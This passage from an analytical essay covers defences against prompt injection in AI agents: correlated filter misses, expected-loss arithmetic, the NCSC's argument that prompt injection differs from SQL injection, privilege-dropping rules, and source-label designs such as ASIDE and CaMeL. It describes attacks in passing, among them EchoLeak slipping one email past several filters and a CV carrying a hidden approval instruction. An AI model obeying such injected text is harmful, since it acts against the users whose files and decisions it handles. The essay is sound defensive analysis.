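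Rust also made development easier. For medium and large changes, Google's engineers had to roll back Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code, and reviews took about 25% less time. In contrast, most designs that separate instructions from data in agents reduce the number of tasks the agents complete, so companies have less reason to adopt them than Google had to adopt Rust.

Google concentrated on new code and didn't have to rewrite Android. It relied partly on flaws in old code becoming rarer as engineers find and fix them. But Android still contains a lot of C++. Its November 2026 security bulletin listed 216 vulnerabilities of all kinds, 23 of them critical, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in a C++ file that could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user. Google knew of no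 attacks that used it. Google rated the flaw critical, and it assigns such ratings on the assumption that an attacker has turned off or bypassed Android's other protections.

### When two filters make 99%

Suppose two filters each stop 90% of attacks. People often multiply the two miss rates, 10% and 10%, and conclude that only 1% of attacks will get through both. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

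Only 1% of attacks get through both filters only if filter B misses 10% of the attacks that filter A misses, which means that the filters fail independently. If B misses half of them, 5% get through and the combined prevention rate is 95%. If B misses all of them, the rate stays at A's 90%. The rate can also exceed 99% if B is especially good at stopping the attacks that A misses.

Filters tend to miss the same attacks because some attacks are harder for all of them to catch. Suppose 80% of attacks are crude and two filters each catch all of them. The other 20% are well written, and each filter independently catches half of these. Each filter then stops 90% of attacks overall. Together they miss a quarter of the well-written ones, which is 5% of all attacks, so the pair stops 95%. An attacker who sends only well-written attacks gets past the same two filters 25% of the time.

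Two memory defences, canaries and address randomisation, both depend on attackers not knowing certain values, so a single flaw that lets an attacker read memory can defeat both. Vander Stoep notes that when flaws are common, attackers can chain several of them to get past defences, including those aimed specifically at memory attacks. The prompt injection attack EchoLeak used a single email to get past a classifier, a link filter and a restriction on images, and Nasr and colleagues beat several detectors used together.

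A second layer of defence helps most when it depends on something different from the first. The one potential vulnerability in Android's Rust code was an overflow in an image library. Android's memory allocator, which gives programs memory, surrounds some blocks with unwritable guard pages. The overflow would have hit one of these and crashed the program before overwriting anything useful to an attacker. This protection doesn't rely on detecting an attack, so disguising the image would not have helped. For the email assistant, a classifier and a fixed list of permitted recipients work better together than two classifiers, because an attacker can't change the list by rewording the email.

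Even then, nobody can calculate the combined rate from the two separate rates, so evaluators have to attack the complete system with both defences switched on. They should also count false alarms again, because if each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and these errors are independent, the pair blocks almost 2%.

### What a missed attack costs

Spam filters are often given as proof that imperfect detection can be good enough. Whether that carries over to prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains from each miss:

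expected loss = attempts × miss rate × cost of a miss

If a spam filter misses 1% of the 10,000 spam messages a user receives in a year, deleting the 100 missed messages at five seconds each takes about eight minutes. If 10,000 injections reach the email assistant in a year and a detector misses 1%, the assistant could obey 100 of them. At $10,000 each, the loss would be $1 million. To keep the expected loss to $100 a year if the assistant obeys every injection the detector misses, the detector could miss at most one in a million, which is a prevention rate of 99.9999%.

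Phishing falls between these cases. A missed phishing email can be very expensive, but only if the recipient believes it and acts on it. An assistant with permission to send files may act on an injected instruction immediately.

Web application firewalls, which block website requests that look like attacks, including SQL injection, are a closer comparison. One missed request can expose a whole database. An attacker can keep rewording a request, and one that passes one firewall will probably pass others with the same rules. OWASP's guidance on SQL injection links to a separate guide to getting past these firewalls, and CISA and the FBI call attempts to clean dangerous input brittle and often easy to bypass. Firewalls are also less reliable when an attack looks like an ordinary request. For example, MITRE says a firewall may not detect authorisation flaws unless someone has trained it on the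 particular application.

A firewall is still useful because it can block common attacks while programmers repair the code behind it. Once the code uses parameterised queries, a SQL injection that gets past the firewall has no effect. A prompt injection detector, however, is often the main defence, and if it misses a malicious email, the model may follow the instructions in it. The detector is therefore much more useful when the agent's permissions are already limited than when the agent can send any file to anyone.

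### The National Cyber Security Centre's objection

The NCSC once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future" (Malwarebytes, *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC*, 2025). In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned that the comparison was dangerous because developers who accept it may expect an equivalent of the parameterised query to solve the problem.

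David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that a database distinguishes instructions, which its engine carries out, from data, which it stores or compares. A parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction. Training, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to impose one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it.

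David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save some output and names the billing file as the destination. The compiler overwrites the file because it can't distinguish its own permissions from the user's.

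Programmers can fix that compiler by making the user supply the permission along with the file name. The system then refuses the request, since the user has no permission to supply. CaMeL applies a related idea when it attaches a record of permitted readers to each value. David C objects that a language model is "inherently confusable", because any text it reads might change what it does. He says developers should therefore limit the damage rather than count on a fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, that system may not be a good use for a language model.

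This leads to a design rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the email assistant has read the stranger's message, it could no longer search the user's files, because the stranger can't. FIDES uses its labels to enforce a more flexible version of this rule. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may give a warning.

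The rule doesn't cover every case. David C's own example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a model will approve it for interview. The model needs no special privilege to give a wrong score, because scoring CVs is what it is used for. An employer could limit the harm by having a person read the CVs, but taking away the model's tools would not make the score more reliable.

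### Whether source labels restore the comparison

SQL did not always separate instructions from data as clearly as David C's contrast suggests. A SQL request is also a single string, and the language "makes no real distinction between the control and data planes", according to a description quoted in ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws*. The separation became secure only when programs began to send the values separately from the command. On this view, a chat prompt resembles the older kind of SQL request, and the remedy is to give the model a separate channel that identifies the source of each token.

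Pant and colleagues compare separate channels for instructions and data to non-executable memory, and describe ASIDE's rotated embeddings as an early example of the separation they say transformers need. An email's author can't undo the rotation, just as a website visitor's input can't change the structure of a parameterised query.

A parameterised query keeps a value separate from the command and ensures that the database never interprets it as part of the command. ASIDE provides only the separation, by rotating the data's tokens. Whether the model obeys instructions in those tokens still depends on its training. In one set of tests, attacks on ASIDE models succeeded 36% of the time, a failure rate that would make parameterised queries useless against SQL injection.

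David C therefore seems right about existing models, including those with source labels. The case for "never" is weaker because a hard mask already guarantees separation, though it makes the text unreadable, and nobody has proved that a less drastic design must fail.

The comparison with SQL also fits a whole system much better than it fits a model. In CaMeL, the program of tool calls corresponds to the query and the email's contents correspond to the value, and ordinary software keeps the two separate whatever the model would have done. David C recommends designs of this kind and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on them.
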